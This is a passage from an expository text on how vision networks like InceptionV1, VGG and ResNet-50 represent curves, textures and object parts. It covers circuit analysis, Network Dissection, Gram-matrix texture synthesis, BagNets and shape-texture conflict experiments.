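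The fourth layer, called mixed3a, adds detectors for larger curves, small circles, eyes and triangles. It also has channels with no everyday name, such as one that detects the absence of colour. Almost all of that channel's large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so anything colourful suppresses it. The name "triangle detector" can mislead, because later layers mostly use these channels to detect several edges at once, or as one of many signs of a convex boundary, and seldom to detect triangles.

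By the fifth layer, mixed3b, there are detectors for object boundaries, spirals and crude small heads. One family responds to fur that parts, like the hair on a person's head. These detectors combine detectors of fur at different angles, positioned so that the hairs converge, and so respond to a texture in a particular arrangement. Many other channels in this layer are hard to describe simply. Some seem to be partway to detecting a part of an animal but still respond to many other things.

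The features that get the most attention make up a small share of these layers. The group's main study of curves covered ten channels in mixed3b, about 2 per cent of the layer. A channel can be important even if few others resemble it, but the curve detectors alone make these layers look tidier than they are.

### Seven arguments about curves

The curve detectors in mixed3b respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each preferring a different orientation. Olah and colleagues chose them as a test case because almost everyone accepts that networks contain edge detectors, while many researchers doubt that they contain detectors for things like ears. Curves lie in between. The seven arguments that these channels really detect curves each address a different way of being mistaken:

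1. Feature visualisation reliably produces curves. This counts against the possibility that curves merely accompany whatever truly excites the channel, such as a colour or a kind of object.
2. The photographs that excite a channel most contain curves at the expected angle, and those that excite it moderately contain flatter or slightly turned ones. This makes it unlikely that the computed picture is a freak that has nothing to do with real images, or that the channel does something quite different at ordinary strengths.
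3. Drawn curves excite the channels too, on various backgrounds, while straight lines and sharp corners do so only weakly. Many of the top photographs for one channel were of clocks. A plain drawn arc has no hands or numerals, so a strong response to it rules out a clock detector.
4. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one channel's response faded as the next one's grew. This rules out a collection of unrelated detectors that happen to like curved things.
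5. The weights leading into a channel amount to a method for detecting curves. A second, hidden cause of the response would need weights of its own, and the researchers saw no sign of one among the large weights. They did not understand the many small ones.
6. Later channels that receive strong input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces. If the rest of the network used these channels as clock detectors, their connections would look different.
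7. The researchers set weights by hand, following their own explanation, and the result behaved much like the original. An explanation that had left out an essential step would probably have failed here.

The most demanding of these tests uses detectors built by hand. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the hand-built detectors with the trained ones on drawn curves and found that they responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations. The two could still respond differently to photographs, which contain much that a drawing lacks.

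Olah and colleagues concede that all seven arguments together could miss a rare second cause. A closer study of one channel gives some idea of how much other causes could contribute. Without seeing the channel's responses, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. Strong responses came almost entirely from curves, but weak responses were far more common, and many came from images in the other categories. When the group weighted every response by its strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the total. Some of the remainder came from curves he had overlooked, and some was probably noise.

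The channels are also sensitive to changes in angle or curvature that a person can barely see, which sometimes shift the response by several standard deviations. They respond a little to straight edges at the right angle, and slightly more to a curve with short lines sticking out of it, like the spokes of a wheel, than to a plain curve. The reason for this preference is unknown, but one suggestion is that it lets later layers use the same channels to detect fur.

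A radius of 60 pixels is large in an image 224 pixels wide, and a single hair rarely curves on that scale. The detectors respond to curves with a wide range of radii, but the curves that activate them most strongly are closer to outlines than to textures.

### How weights assemble a curve

With a five-by-five window, 25 weights connect each channel in one layer to each channel in the next. Arranged in a square, these weights show where the earlier feature raises the later channel's activation and where it lowers it.

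The map of weights between a curve detector and an earlier, smaller curve detector with the same orientation shows a curve, with strongly positive weights along an arc and slightly negative or close to zero weights around it. If the earlier detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. If the two orientations differ a little, the positive weights are often stronger at the end of the arc where the orientations match better. Across the family of curve detectors, the whole map rotates with the detector's orientation.

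These maps resemble the weights of the corner detector described earlier, which responds less when its edges are rearranged. A channel that measures only the total amount of edge would have equal weights. The network learned the maps by training on labels such as "tabby cat", without anyone designing them.

The published maps are approximate. InceptionV1 computes many of these channels in two steps, with a rectification in between, and the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together, ignoring the rectification. This could distort the size of individual weights, but it is unlikely to have produced neat arcs that turn with the detector.

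### Two textures side by side

Curve detectors were a reasonable guess, since biologists had already found them in animals. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of detectors that the researchers had not expected, made up of fifteen channels in mixed3a, or 6 per cent of that layer. Each responds when one side of its receptive field has fine detail (high spatial frequency, meaning that brightness changes rapidly from place to place) and the other side is smooth or blurred (low spatial frequency).

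Photographs that activate these channels typically show a hummingbird's head feathers or the lattice of a microphone against an out-of-focus background. The channels also respond to the boundary between the brushed metal of a music player and its shiny screen, which lies within a single object. As with curves, the researchers tested the channels on artificial patterns, which they rotated through all angles while varying how much the two sides differed. Each channel responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the channels covered all angles.

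The weights show how the channels work. The strongest inputs come from two groups of channels in the layer below, the same two groups for the whole family. One group responds to fine texture and the other to coarse texture, in both cases almost regardless of the texture's angle. If H is the amount of fine texture on one side and L the amount of coarse texture, a detector for fine detail on the left computes roughly

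max(0, H(left) − L(left) + L(right) − H(right)).

With feathers on the left (H = 1, L = 0) and blur on the right (H = 0, L = 1), the response is 2. Swapping the sides gives a sum of −2 and a response of 0. Feathers on both sides give 1 − 1 = 0, and blur on both sides also gives 0.

This feature fits neither account neatly, because it depends on how the image is arranged at a large scale but not at a small one. Its inputs measure texture, so rearranging the feathers within the left half should change its response little, but swapping the two halves eliminates the response.

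Photographers tend to focus on their subject and let the background blur, so a change in sharpness often marks the edge of an object, even where brightness and colour hardly change. The next layer, mixed3b, uses the feature to find these edges. Of its twenty channels with the largest total weights from this family, eight help to detect boundaries of some sort. These boundary detectors also take input from edges and colour contrasts, so the network detects an object's outline partly from texture, whereas the textbook account builds it from edges. Most of them respond the same way whichever side is sharp. Some later channels have negative weights from the family, so a boundary in the middle of what should be one object lowers their activation.

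*Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity* (Entezari and Bair, 2019) reported much the same finding in AlexNet, an older network, a few months before Olah and colleagues described it, so the claim that nobody had anticipated it needs some qualification. Entezari and Bair started from a report that some cells in the visual cortex of monkeys respond more strongly to blurred shapes than to sharp ones, and showed the network 362 simple shapes at seven levels of blur. This test missed most of the relevant units, because blurring a whole shape strengthens the response from one half of the receptive field and weakens it from the other. After inspecting all 256 channels of the second layer by eye, they judged that 36 responded mainly to a boundary between sharp and blurred regions. They connected these channels to research on how animals detect boundaries between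 textures, and predicted that similar cells might be found in the brain.

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported similar cells in mice. They recorded thousands of cells while the mice looked at 5,100 photographs, then trained a convolutional network to predict each cell's response. For each cell, they used the network to generate twenty images that were as different as possible but were all predicted to excite the cell strongly, and showed these to the same mice. On average, the images produced about 75 per cent of the response to the cell's single best image. Many cells responded strongly when one part of the receptive field contained any piece of a certain fine texture and the other part contained a particular coarse pattern in a fixed place. The division between the two parts tended to fall along the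 boundaries of objects.

The match between the mouse and InceptionV1 is partial, since the coarse half requires a specific pattern in the mouse, while almost any smooth region works in the network. Still, the feature is unlikely to be a quirk of one network, because *High-Low Frequency Detectors* also reports close counterparts in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50, all about 30 per cent of the way through the network, and some candidates in an AlexNet trained on photographs of places.

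### Wheels, windows and dog heads

After mixed3b, the evidence comes more from pictures and less from traced weights. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* covers the remaining layers, 4a to 5b. Layer 4a has channels for bookshelves and for dogs' eyes. Layer 4b has channels for billiard balls and for trees in front of a sky, and 4c has channels for wheels, houses and dogs on leashes. Layer 4d has channels for the snouts of particular kinds of animal, and others that respond to several unrelated things.

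Although this looks like progress from parts to objects, some later channels still respond to texture. In 4e, some channels distinguish animal species, while others respond to cat fur or to the surfaces of ice cream, bread and cauliflower. A channel for turtle shells also responds to fretted instruments, and another responds to both sombreros and satellite dishes. Candles and traffic lights appear in 5a. The pictures for 5b, the last of these layers, are mostly jumbled collages, and its channels don't seem to represent particularly meaningful ideas.

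Olah and colleagues traced a few circuits in this part of the network. One channel in layer 4c detects cars. Its weights are positive for wheels at the bottom of the area it covers and for car windows at the top, so a wheel above a car window would count for much less. In the next layer, which has no comparable car channel, the network spreads the car signal over channels that mainly detect dogs. This makes those channels polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things.

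ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 devotes many channels to them. Its circuit for detecting dog heads runs through four layers. For three layers, left-facing and right-facing heads have separate pathways, which contain similar channels and suppress each other at every step. Later channels take positive input from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way. In channels for a head with a neck, the weights for the head are positive only on the correct side of the neck. Where the two pathways join, the areas of positive weight extend in opposite directions, so that the snouts end up in the same place.

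A network that ignored the arrangement of parts would not need this circuit. Olah and colleagues point out that the network could have responded to a dog facing either way by detecting a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They were surprised that training had produced the more elaborate solution. They briefly note that the parts of a head also influence the later head detectors directly, without going through the left and right pathways. They don't report how much each route contributes to the final response, and they had not yet tested their account of the circuit by editing its weights.

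### What the weights settle

When a unit's weights for a feature vary by position, the unit's response depends on where that feature occurs. This follows from the arithmetic and doesn't depend on judging how a picture looks. It refutes the strongest form of the texture account, in which every unit past the first layers measures how much of a feature is present, regardless of where it is.

The weights in layers 4a to 4e of InceptionV1 relate features over limited distances. These layers represent a 224-pixel image on a grid of 14 by 14 positions, so one step on the grid is 16 pixels. The widest window in these layers is five positions across, and the centres of its outermost positions are 64 pixels apart, less than a third of the image's width. Each position also draws on a large area of the image, and later layers can combine the results again. Even so, the weights in any one map more often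 relate features about as far apart as a wheel and a car window than features at opposite ends of a large animal.

The weights also don't require the full arrangement of parts, because the network adds its inputs. Suppose a car channel computes max(0, 0.6 · wheel + 0.6 · window − 0.5), where each input measures how strongly that part is detected in the right place. A wheel and a window, each with strength 1, give 0.7, and so does a wheel of strength 2 with no window. The weights raise the channel's output for wheels below windows, but only an experiment on whole images can show how often a wheel alone is enough to activate it.

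The names given to the input channels also need checking. Calling an earlier channel a snout detector assumes that it responds to the shape of a snout, when it may respond to short fur around something dark and shiny. The dog head detector would then respond to an arrangement of textures, much as the high-low frequency detectors do on a smaller scale. Tracing every input back to the pixels would settle this. Researchers have done so for curves, but the number of connections grows with each layer, and polysemantic channels make the tracing harder. If two connected channels each respond to five different things, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

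### Counting the concepts

Examples chosen by researchers can't show how common each kind of feature is. *Network Dissection* (2017) replaces the researcher's eye with a score. It uses a large set of images in which people have marked the regions that show each of many concepts: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each channel, the method keeps only the strongest half a per cent of responses, enlarges the map of those responses to the size of the image, and compares it with the marked regions. The score is

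IoU = (area where response and concept overlap) / (area covered by either),

totalled over all the images. IoU stands for "intersection over union". A channel takes the name of its best-scoring concept, and counts as a detector if the score reaches 0.04.

That is a lenient standard. If the response and the concept cover equal areas, an overlap of less than 8 per cent of each is enough.

*Network Dissection* reports that colours and textures dominate the first two layers of AlexNet and that more parts and objects appear in the fifth. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, has published lists of detectors, the channels that match some concept, for individual layers. In the first layer of a network trained on ImageNet, CSAIL counts 13 detectors among 96 channels: six for textures, six for colours and one for sky. In the third layer of a network trained on photographs of places, it finds 101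 detectors among 384 channels, covering 38 concepts, including many textures such as "honeycombed" and "striped". In the fifth layer of the same network, it finds 102 among 256, covering 64 concepts that include buses, pool tables, wheels and heads. The share of channels that are detectors rises from 14 to 26 to 40 per cent across these layers, although the first figure comes from a different network.

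The trend matches the findings from the tour of InceptionV1, and the method behind it relies less on the researcher's judgement. Training also affects which detectors a network learns. Networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles, had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors.

The method can find only the concepts on its list, which doesn't include edges at 45 degrees, curves or changes in sharpness. Most first-layer channels in networks like these are edge or colour filters, yet 83 of the 96 match nothing on the list. Five of the six texture detectors are labelled "veined", but they may well be edge filters for which "veined" was the closest label available. A count showing more texture detectors than shape detectors in early layers is therefore weak evidence about edges. In layer mixed3b of InceptionV1, the best match for one channel is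 "cat", but on inspection the channel seems to detect whiskers pointing left.

Object labels have the opposite problem, because a channel that responds to tabby fur will overlap with regions marked "cat" just as one that responds to a cat's outline might. The score depends on where the channel responds, not on which feature of that place causes the response. For what appears to be a network after only a few steps of training, one of MIT CSAIL's lists already includes 55 detectors among the 384 channels of the third layer, with names such as "sky", "grass" and "chequered". Such a network has hardly learned anything about skies, so a channel can probably get the "sky" label by responding to smooth, bright patches.

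### Features spread over several channels

All of this work took the single channel as its unit of study. If the network stores some features as combinations of channels, a catalogue of channels will miss them. Researchers search for such combinations with sparse autoencoders, the second networks mentioned earlier. A sparse autoencoder takes the list x of all the channels' responses at one position and rewrites it as

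x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern across the channels, and each f is the strength of that pattern in this case. There are more patterns than channels, but training allows only a few to be active at once, either by penalising the total of the f's or by setting all but the largest few to zero.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method to the first five layers. For some orientations, none of the known curve detectors responded well, although Olah and colleagues had written that the family covered the full circle. The autoencoder found further curve features that filled several of these gaps. It also split a puzzling channel, which responded to curves in two very different directions, into one feature for each direction and a third for both. When Gorton raised the penalty, the third feature weakened and the other two grew stronger,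 which suggests that the combination was partly a product of the method.

Gorton also examined a boundary detector in mixed3b that preferred boundaries with fur on one side. The autoencoder separated it into a general boundary feature and a boundary feature specific to fur, both at the same angle. The channel carried some information about both shape and texture, so a researcher who looked only at the channel might have argued for either. Gorton calls the work a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic count.

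*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) went on to layers 4a to 4e and allowed 32 active features at a time. Many features in 4b responded to animals facing left or right, or standing on one side of the picture. To find connections between features, Bozoukov removed one feature's response and looked for what changed most in the next layer. In one circuit, features for left-facing and right-facing animals in 4b fed a feature for animal faces in 4c, which fed three features in 4d, two for dogs' legs and one for dogs with fluffy white fur.

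The first half of this circuit resembles the dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues had found by reading weights, and the agreement between the two methods lends it some support. In the second half, a feature for fur comes after a feature for faces, which reverses the usual order. This is only one example, and the computed pictures for these layers are so abstract that Bozoukov relied on photographs to interpret them. Both studies trained their autoencoders mainly on positions with strong responses, which saves computing time but leaves out most backgrounds, so features for grass, water or sky may be more common than their examples suggest.

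Even the 2025 study used a network from 2014. Vision transformers can compare distant patches from the first layer onwards, so they don't have to build large shapes from neighbouring pieces. Few patches activate their early features, which suggests that they too begin with small, local patterns, but this doesn't show that they assemble curves or heads the way InceptionV1 does.

### How far each account gets

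The early layers of InceptionV1 build lines from edges, curves from lines, and circles and spirals from curves, as textbooks describe. The evidence is strongest for the curve detectors, which are supported by seven arguments that are unlikely to all be wrong. The car and dog-head circuits extend the same principle to object parts, but the evidence for them is weaker.

The rival account is right that many of the intermediate steps have no everyday name, and that the network still uses texture after its early layers. Some texture channels help to detect the boundaries of objects, and others are still present in layer 4e, well after detectors for eyes and wheels have appeared. A good part of the network can fairly be described as a hierarchy of patterns "like textures", as long as that includes textures with a definite left and right.

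Neither set of findings covers the outline of a whole object. The largest arrangements of parts researchers have traced through the weights are about the size of a head on a neck or a wheel under a window. After layer 5b, InceptionV1 averages each channel over all positions, so the final layer receives only how much of each feature the image contained.

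## How can a network recognise objects from texture alone?

InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 average each channel's activations across the image before their final layer, and this average doesn't depend on where each activation occurred. If the last channels detected only small patterns, such as fur or eyes, the network would have to choose a label based on how much fur and how many eyes the image contained, regardless of where they were. Those amounts are enough to label most ImageNet photographs correctly, but it is harder to establish that ordinary networks work this way.

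### What an average cannot record

Suppose an image has only four positions, in a row, and a layer has two channels, one for fur and one for grass. In the first image, fur and grass alternate:

fur: (1, 0, 1, 0)
grass: (0, 1, 0, 1)

A second image has the same values in a different order, with all the fur on the left:

fur: (1, 1, 0, 0)
grass: (0, 0, 1, 1)

Each channel averages 0.5 in both images. If a class has a weight of 3 for fur and −1 for grass, its score is 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 1 for both images. Any other weights would also give the two images the same score.

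The network could also apply the weights first, which gives (3, −1, 3, −1) for the first image, and then average these four numbers to get 1 again. An average followed by a linear layer is therefore equivalent to a vote in which each position contributes evidence for each class independently of the other positions.

The Gram matrix, which Olah and colleagues used to compare computed pictures, discards position in the same way, because each entry is the product of two channels' responses summed over all positions.

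In the first image, fur with fur gives 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2, grass with grass also gives 2, and fur with grass gives 0, because the two never occur at the same position. The second image has the same four products in a different order, so its matrix is identical.

The Gram matrix does record whether two channels respond in the same places, which their averages don't. If the grass channel's responses were (1, 0, 1, 0), the same as the fur channel's, both averages would still be 0.5, but the entry for fur with grass would rise from 0 to 2. With one channel for stripes and another for orange, the matrix can distinguish an image of orange stripes from one with stripes in one place and plain orange in another.

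### From 710 measurements to a trained network

Building a new image from such statistics can show what they preserve. Portilla and Simoncelli did this with filters of four sizes and four angles, describing each greyscale texture with 710 numbers. They tested each group of numbers by leaving it out. Without the correlations between the strengths of neighbouring filter responses, the high-contrast points in the new texture no longer lined up along edges. Without the numbers that distinguish an edge from a line, textures looked flatter and lost the detail of their shadows. Another group preserved repeating patterns, and the last recorded the distribution of brightness. Portilla and Simoncelli had built this list by adding a measurement whenever a family of textures came out visibly wrong.

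Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the hand-made filters with VGG-19, a network of 16 convolutional layers trained on ImageNet, and the hand-picked list with Gram matrices. Their method has four steps:

1. Run a photograph of a texture through the network and compute a Gram matrix G for each chosen layer.
2. Run an image of random noise through the network and compute its matrices Ĝ.
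3. Add up the squared differences between the two sets of matrices, Σ (G(i, j) − Ĝ(i, j))², with a scaling factor for each layer.
4. Compute the gradient of this total with respect to every pixel, change the pixels to reduce it, and repeat.

This is close to feature visualisation, except that the image has to match a set of statistics instead of exciting one unit as much as possible.

Gatys and colleagues got results barely more structured than noise when they matched only the first layer, but when they matched every layer up to the fourth pooling step, the generated versions of natural textures were almost indistinguishable from the originals. The method did worse on very regular patterns such as brick walls, and *Incorporating long-range consistency in CNN-based texture generation* (2016) is one of several attempts to add the missing long-range structure.

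The full set of matrices contains about 852,000 numbers, but Gatys and colleagues reduced this to 177,000 with hardly any loss of quality. Even 1,024 plain channel averages produced "interesting textures". ResNet-50 also passes channel averages to its final layer, although Gatys and colleagues took theirs from earlier layers.

A convincing synthetic texture does not show that the network behind it has learned about textures in particular. Gatys and colleagues found that VGG-19 with random weights failed to produce convincing textures, and concluded that the learned filters were crucial. But in *GramStatTexNet*, DuTell, Yun and colleagues (2026) computed a Gram matrix over fixed edge-like filters of known size, angle and colour, with no training on objects, and produced textures of competitive quality using about one thirtieth as many numbers. VGG-19's textures scored better on similarity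 measures that rely on deep networks, while the fixed filters did better on most of the older measures. Simple filters can therefore reproduce surface appearance, given enough correlations between them, but labelling objects requires more, as the later layers of VGG-19 show.

### What a hierarchy of textures is

Gatys and colleagues also applied their method to an ordinary photograph of an object. The new image kept small regions of the photograph intact but scattered them. The intact regions became larger as the researchers matched more layers.

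An image synthesised to match a network's texture statistics can keep recognisable parts of objects because units in the deeper layers respond to large patches of the image. In VGG-19, a unit's receptive field is 6 pixels wide after the first pooling step, 16 after the second, 52 after the third and 124 after the fourth. To reproduce a layer's statistics, the new image must contain patterns that excite the same channels together. For a channel that detects an eye, the pattern must have the parts of an eye in roughly the right arrangement, but it can appear anywhere in the image because the Gram matrix does not record position. Neighbouring receptive fields overlap, so adjacent pieces must also fit together, which is why the result looks more like a melted photograph than a shuffled set of tiles.

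This gives the phrase "a hierarchy of textures" an exact meaning. Each layer's statistics describe local patterns up to a certain size, which increases from one layer to the next. The statistics preserve much of the arrangement inside each pattern but not the positions of the patterns relative to one another.

In the example with fur and grass, suppose the next layer has a channel that responds where fur lies immediately to the left of grass:

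h(k) = max(0, fur(k) + grass(k + 1) − 1).

This happens twice in the first image and only once in the second, so the average of the new channel differs between the two images, although the averages of the two original channels were the same. The information lost by averaging depends on how much of the image each unit covers. If each unit covers most of the image, the average can preserve the arrangement of a whole object.

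Some information about absolute position also survives the summing. Gatys and colleagues noticed that a yellow box near the bottom left corner of one source image reappeared near the bottom left of the synthetic one. VGG-19 surrounds its inputs with a border of zeros, and some of its channels respond only along the edges of the image, so the sums can retain some information about where a feature near the border was.

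### Can these statistics predict the label?

Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier to name the object in a photograph from the Gram matrix of a single layer. Accuracy rose with each deeper layer. Using the matrix from the fifth and last pooling step, the classifier reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.7 per cent, compared with 88.6 per cent for the complete VGG-19. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five highest-ranked.

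The experiment shows that VGG-19's last features are useful regardless of their arrangement, but it doesn't prove that texture is enough, because those features may not be small. By the fifth pooling step, a receptive field is 268 pixels wide, and the photographs were only 224, so a single unit could respond to the outline of a whole animal. The Gram matrix is also a detailed summary, with 131,328 different entries compared with the layer's 25,088 responses (512 channels on a 7 by 7 grid).

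The classifier also learned from labels. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Gram matrices match human texture classes without that help. The study used 5,640 photographs of textures that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as "striped" and "scaly". It computed Gram matrices from twelve convolutional networks, and an algorithm grouped the photographs by the distance between their matrices, without using the class labels. The groups matched the human classes better in later layers, but even the best grouping contained only about 2.7 of a possible 5.5 bits of information about the classes. Two textures with the same name can therefore have quite different Gram matrices. The matrices may still contain the missing information in a form that simple distances do not reveal.

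A more direct test is to scramble a photograph and check whether the network still labels it correctly. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, used Gatys and colleagues' method to turn ImageNet photographs into textures. VGG-16, a slightly shallower relative of VGG-19, was right on 90.1 per cent of the original photographs and 79.4 per cent of the texturised ones, whereas people found many of the texturised images very hard to recognise. VGG-16's design would have allowed it to learn to depend on the layout, because it has no averaging step and its last layers have a separate weight for every position on the grid.

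The method favours VGG-16, because it adjusts each image until the image has the right statistics for a VGG network's features. Brendel and Bethge add that this way of making textures is known not to work with ResNets and DenseNets (a family with many more connections between layers), for reasons nobody fully understands.

*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) reports that most networks still do well when a photograph's patches are shuffled, but that VGG and Inception networks are among the exceptions. VGG networks therefore tolerate texture synthesis but not patch shuffling. One likely reason is that shuffled patches meet in straight seams, which add edges that were not in the photograph, while texture synthesis blends the pieces together. If so, the seams could lower accuracy on shuffled patches, as could the lost arrangement.

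Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, made textures without a neural network. Their program took two patches from each photograph, usually 96 pixels wide, and built a new image one pixel at a time by copying pixels with similar surroundings. An ordinary ResNet-50 still recognised some classes fairly well from these images, including those, such as "dishrag", for which texture is a better clue than shape.

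Ge and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty for treating a photograph as similar to a jumble of its patches. With a strong penalty, accuracy at naming a dog's breed fell from 72.9 to 67.6 per cent, while accuracy at recognising that the picture showed a dog barely changed, from 97.8 to 97.7 per cent. Local patterns seem to matter most for telling similar classes apart, and ImageNet has many similar classes, such as its dog breeds.

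### Networks that see only patches

All of these tests scramble the image without changing the network. Brendel and Bethge also kept the image intact and built networks that cannot use the arrangement of widely separated parts. They called these networks BagNets, after an older method that describes an image as an unordered bag of local features.

A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which most of the three-by-three filters have become one-by-one filters, so that receptive fields stop growing at 9, 17 or 33 pixels. For each patch p of that size, the network computes 2,048 features f(p) and a score for every class. It then averages the scores over all patches:

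score(c) = average over p of [w(c) · f(p)] + b(c).

This is the same kind of vote as in the example with fur and grass. Brendel and Bethge point out that five separate wheels would give such a network more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle would.

The table shows these networks' accuracy on ImageNet. Top-1 accuracy counts only the network's first choice. The top-5 scores and ResNet-50's top-1 score come from Geirhos and colleagues. The other top-1 scores come from *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025).

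| Network | Width of patch | Share of a 224-pixel image | Top-5 | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 0.2% | 70.0% | 41.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.3% | 55.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 2.2% | 86.4% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-50 | no such limit | whole image | 92.9% | 76.1% |

Brendel and Bethge report a slightly higher top-5 score for BagNet-33, 87.6 per cent. With patches of 17 pixels, a BagNet matches AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 made convolutional networks popular. BagNet-33 is about 6 points behind ResNet-50 on top-5 score but 15 behind on first choices, so the top-5 scores make the gap look smaller than it is. Still, few people would have guessed beforehand that a network could choose the right class out of 1,000 more than 60 per cent of the time from patches that each cover a fiftieth of the image.

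Because each patch votes separately, it is easy to see which patches provide the evidence for a label. BagNets identify a tench, a large fish, partly by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers like to be photographed holding one up. They identify flamingos by their beaks, book jackets by lettering and bridegrooms by the place where a suit meets a neck. A BagNet labelled one photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the edges of some sliced cucumber looked like apples. The strength of each vote matters little. When Brendel and Bethge used a suitable threshold to reduce every patch's score to a yes or no, top-5 accuracy fell by only 3 or 4 points.

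However, "texture alone" is a loose description of BagNets, because some of the features they recognise, such as a beak or a typewriter key, are shapes. BagNets ignore how patches are arranged in the image but can use any arrangement within a patch. Their accuracy shows that ImageNet can largely be solved without global shape, but that accuracy could come from texture in the narrow sense, local shape, or both. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and concluded that ordinary convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape.

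### Do ordinary networks work like BagNets?

Even if a task has a simple solution, a network may never find it, or may combine it with something else. Brendel and Bethge therefore compared BagNets with ordinary networks in several ways, and concluded that many networks use a strategy similar to that of BagNets, at least in part.

The class scores of BagNets correlate with those of VGG-16, at 0.70 for the smallest patches, 0.79 for the middle size and 0.88 for the largest. BagNet-33 and ordinary networks also tend to do badly on the same classes. This overlap is only weak evidence that they use the same strategy, because a network that used global shape would also do badly on classes that look nearly alike or have unreliable labels.

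The parts of the image that matter to BagNets also matter to other networks. Brendel and Bethge divided each photograph into 784 small squares and covered the 100 that gave a BagNet the most evidence. When they used BagNet-17 to choose the squares, the average probability that ResNet-50 gave to its original answer fell to 0.26. It fell only to 0.38 with the best of four standard methods for finding important pixels, even though all four had full access to ResNet-50. But, as with the grey square of Zeiler and Fergus, covering part of an image can remove a local pattern and disrupt the arrangement at the same time, so the test cannot separate the two effects.

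A BagNet adds up evidence from separate patches of an image, so if covering a dog's eye lowers the score by 2 and covering its paw lowers it by 1, covering both must lower it by 3, as long as the two covered areas are further apart than the width of a patch. Brendel and Bethge tested whether other networks behave similarly by covering regularly spaced squares that together made up a quarter of each photograph. They covered the squares one at a time, then all together, and measured how well the sum of the separate effects predicted the joint effect. For VGG-16 the prediction was good once the squares were more than about 30 pixels wide, which suggests that distant parts of the image contribute almost independently. The prediction was worse for deeper and more accurate networks.

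This rules out some uses of global shape, such as counting an eye as evidence only if there is a paw in the right place, but not others. The −1, 0, +1 edge filter also adds up its inputs, at least before rectification, yet its response changes if the pixels swap places. A network could add points for an eye near the top of the image and for a paw near the bottom, and it would pass the test even though it depends on position. The correlation would also be perfect if the joint effect were always double the sum.

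The circuits in InceptionV1 are evidence that networks also use the arrangement of parts. The weights of its car detector favour wheels below windows, and the channel's average over the image keeps part of that preference, as the average of h(k) does in the example. Units in the last layers of an ordinary network have receptive fields far wider than 33 pixels, so each unit can respond to how parts are arranged within its field, even though averaging then discards the unit's position. Brendel and Bethge themselves describe VGG-16 as particularly close to a bag of features, and think that deeper networks take larger spatial relationships into account.

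Results from VGG networks may be a poor guide to newer ones. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) checked whether images that are neighbours in one network's representation are also neighbours in another's. For synthetic textures, the representations of three vision transformers largely matched one another, but VGG-19's matched none of them. For photographs of objects, all four representations were much more alike. The comparison included only one convolutional network, and the transformers had different training tasks, so it cannot show whether the networks' design or their training accounts for the difference.

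Doshi and colleagues came closest to testing the inference from BagNets directly. They used an image generator to make sixteen square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, and then a different object, such as an elephant, when rearranged. A network scores a point only if it recognises both objects. A classifier that only counted the pieces would always score zero, because it would give both pictures the same label. Random guessing among the nine possible objects would succeed about once in 81 attempts.

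The three BagNets scored between 1.4 and 5.5 per cent, and ResNet-50 scored 16.7 per cent. ResNet-50 therefore uses some information about arrangement that the BagNets cannot, but not nearly enough to recognise most of the pairs. Two vision transformers of the same size scored 23.6 and 77.8 per cent, although their top-1 accuracy on ImageNet was almost the same, at about 76 and 75 per cent. So two networks can do about equally well on ImageNet but differ greatly in how much they use the arrangement of the pieces.

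## Do networks follow texture when texture and shape disagree?

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the fur and the outline both suggest "cat", so a correct label doesn't show which the network used. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made images with the shape of one class and the texture of another, and recorded which class people and networks chose. Their experiment is the main source of the claim that convolutional networks are biased towards texture. Other researchers have since objected to its images, answer screen, set of labels and the way it computes its result, and two groups have proposed replacements.

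### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle, clock and truck. They also collected 48 photographs of textures, three per category. For animals, these were close-ups of skin or fur. Many man-made objects have no distinctive surface, so for those they often photographed many copies of the same object, such as rows of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

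The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which remove the texture from a picture. But the networks had never seen such pictures during training, so either the unfamiliar style or the missing texture could explain the failure. Geirhos and colleagues therefore wanted images that looked more like photographs.

They used style transfer, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge developed from their method for synthesising textures. An algorithm adjusts the pixels of an image to reduce

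α · Σ (â(x, y, z) − a(x, y, z))² + β · Σ (Ĝ(i, j) − G(i, j))²,

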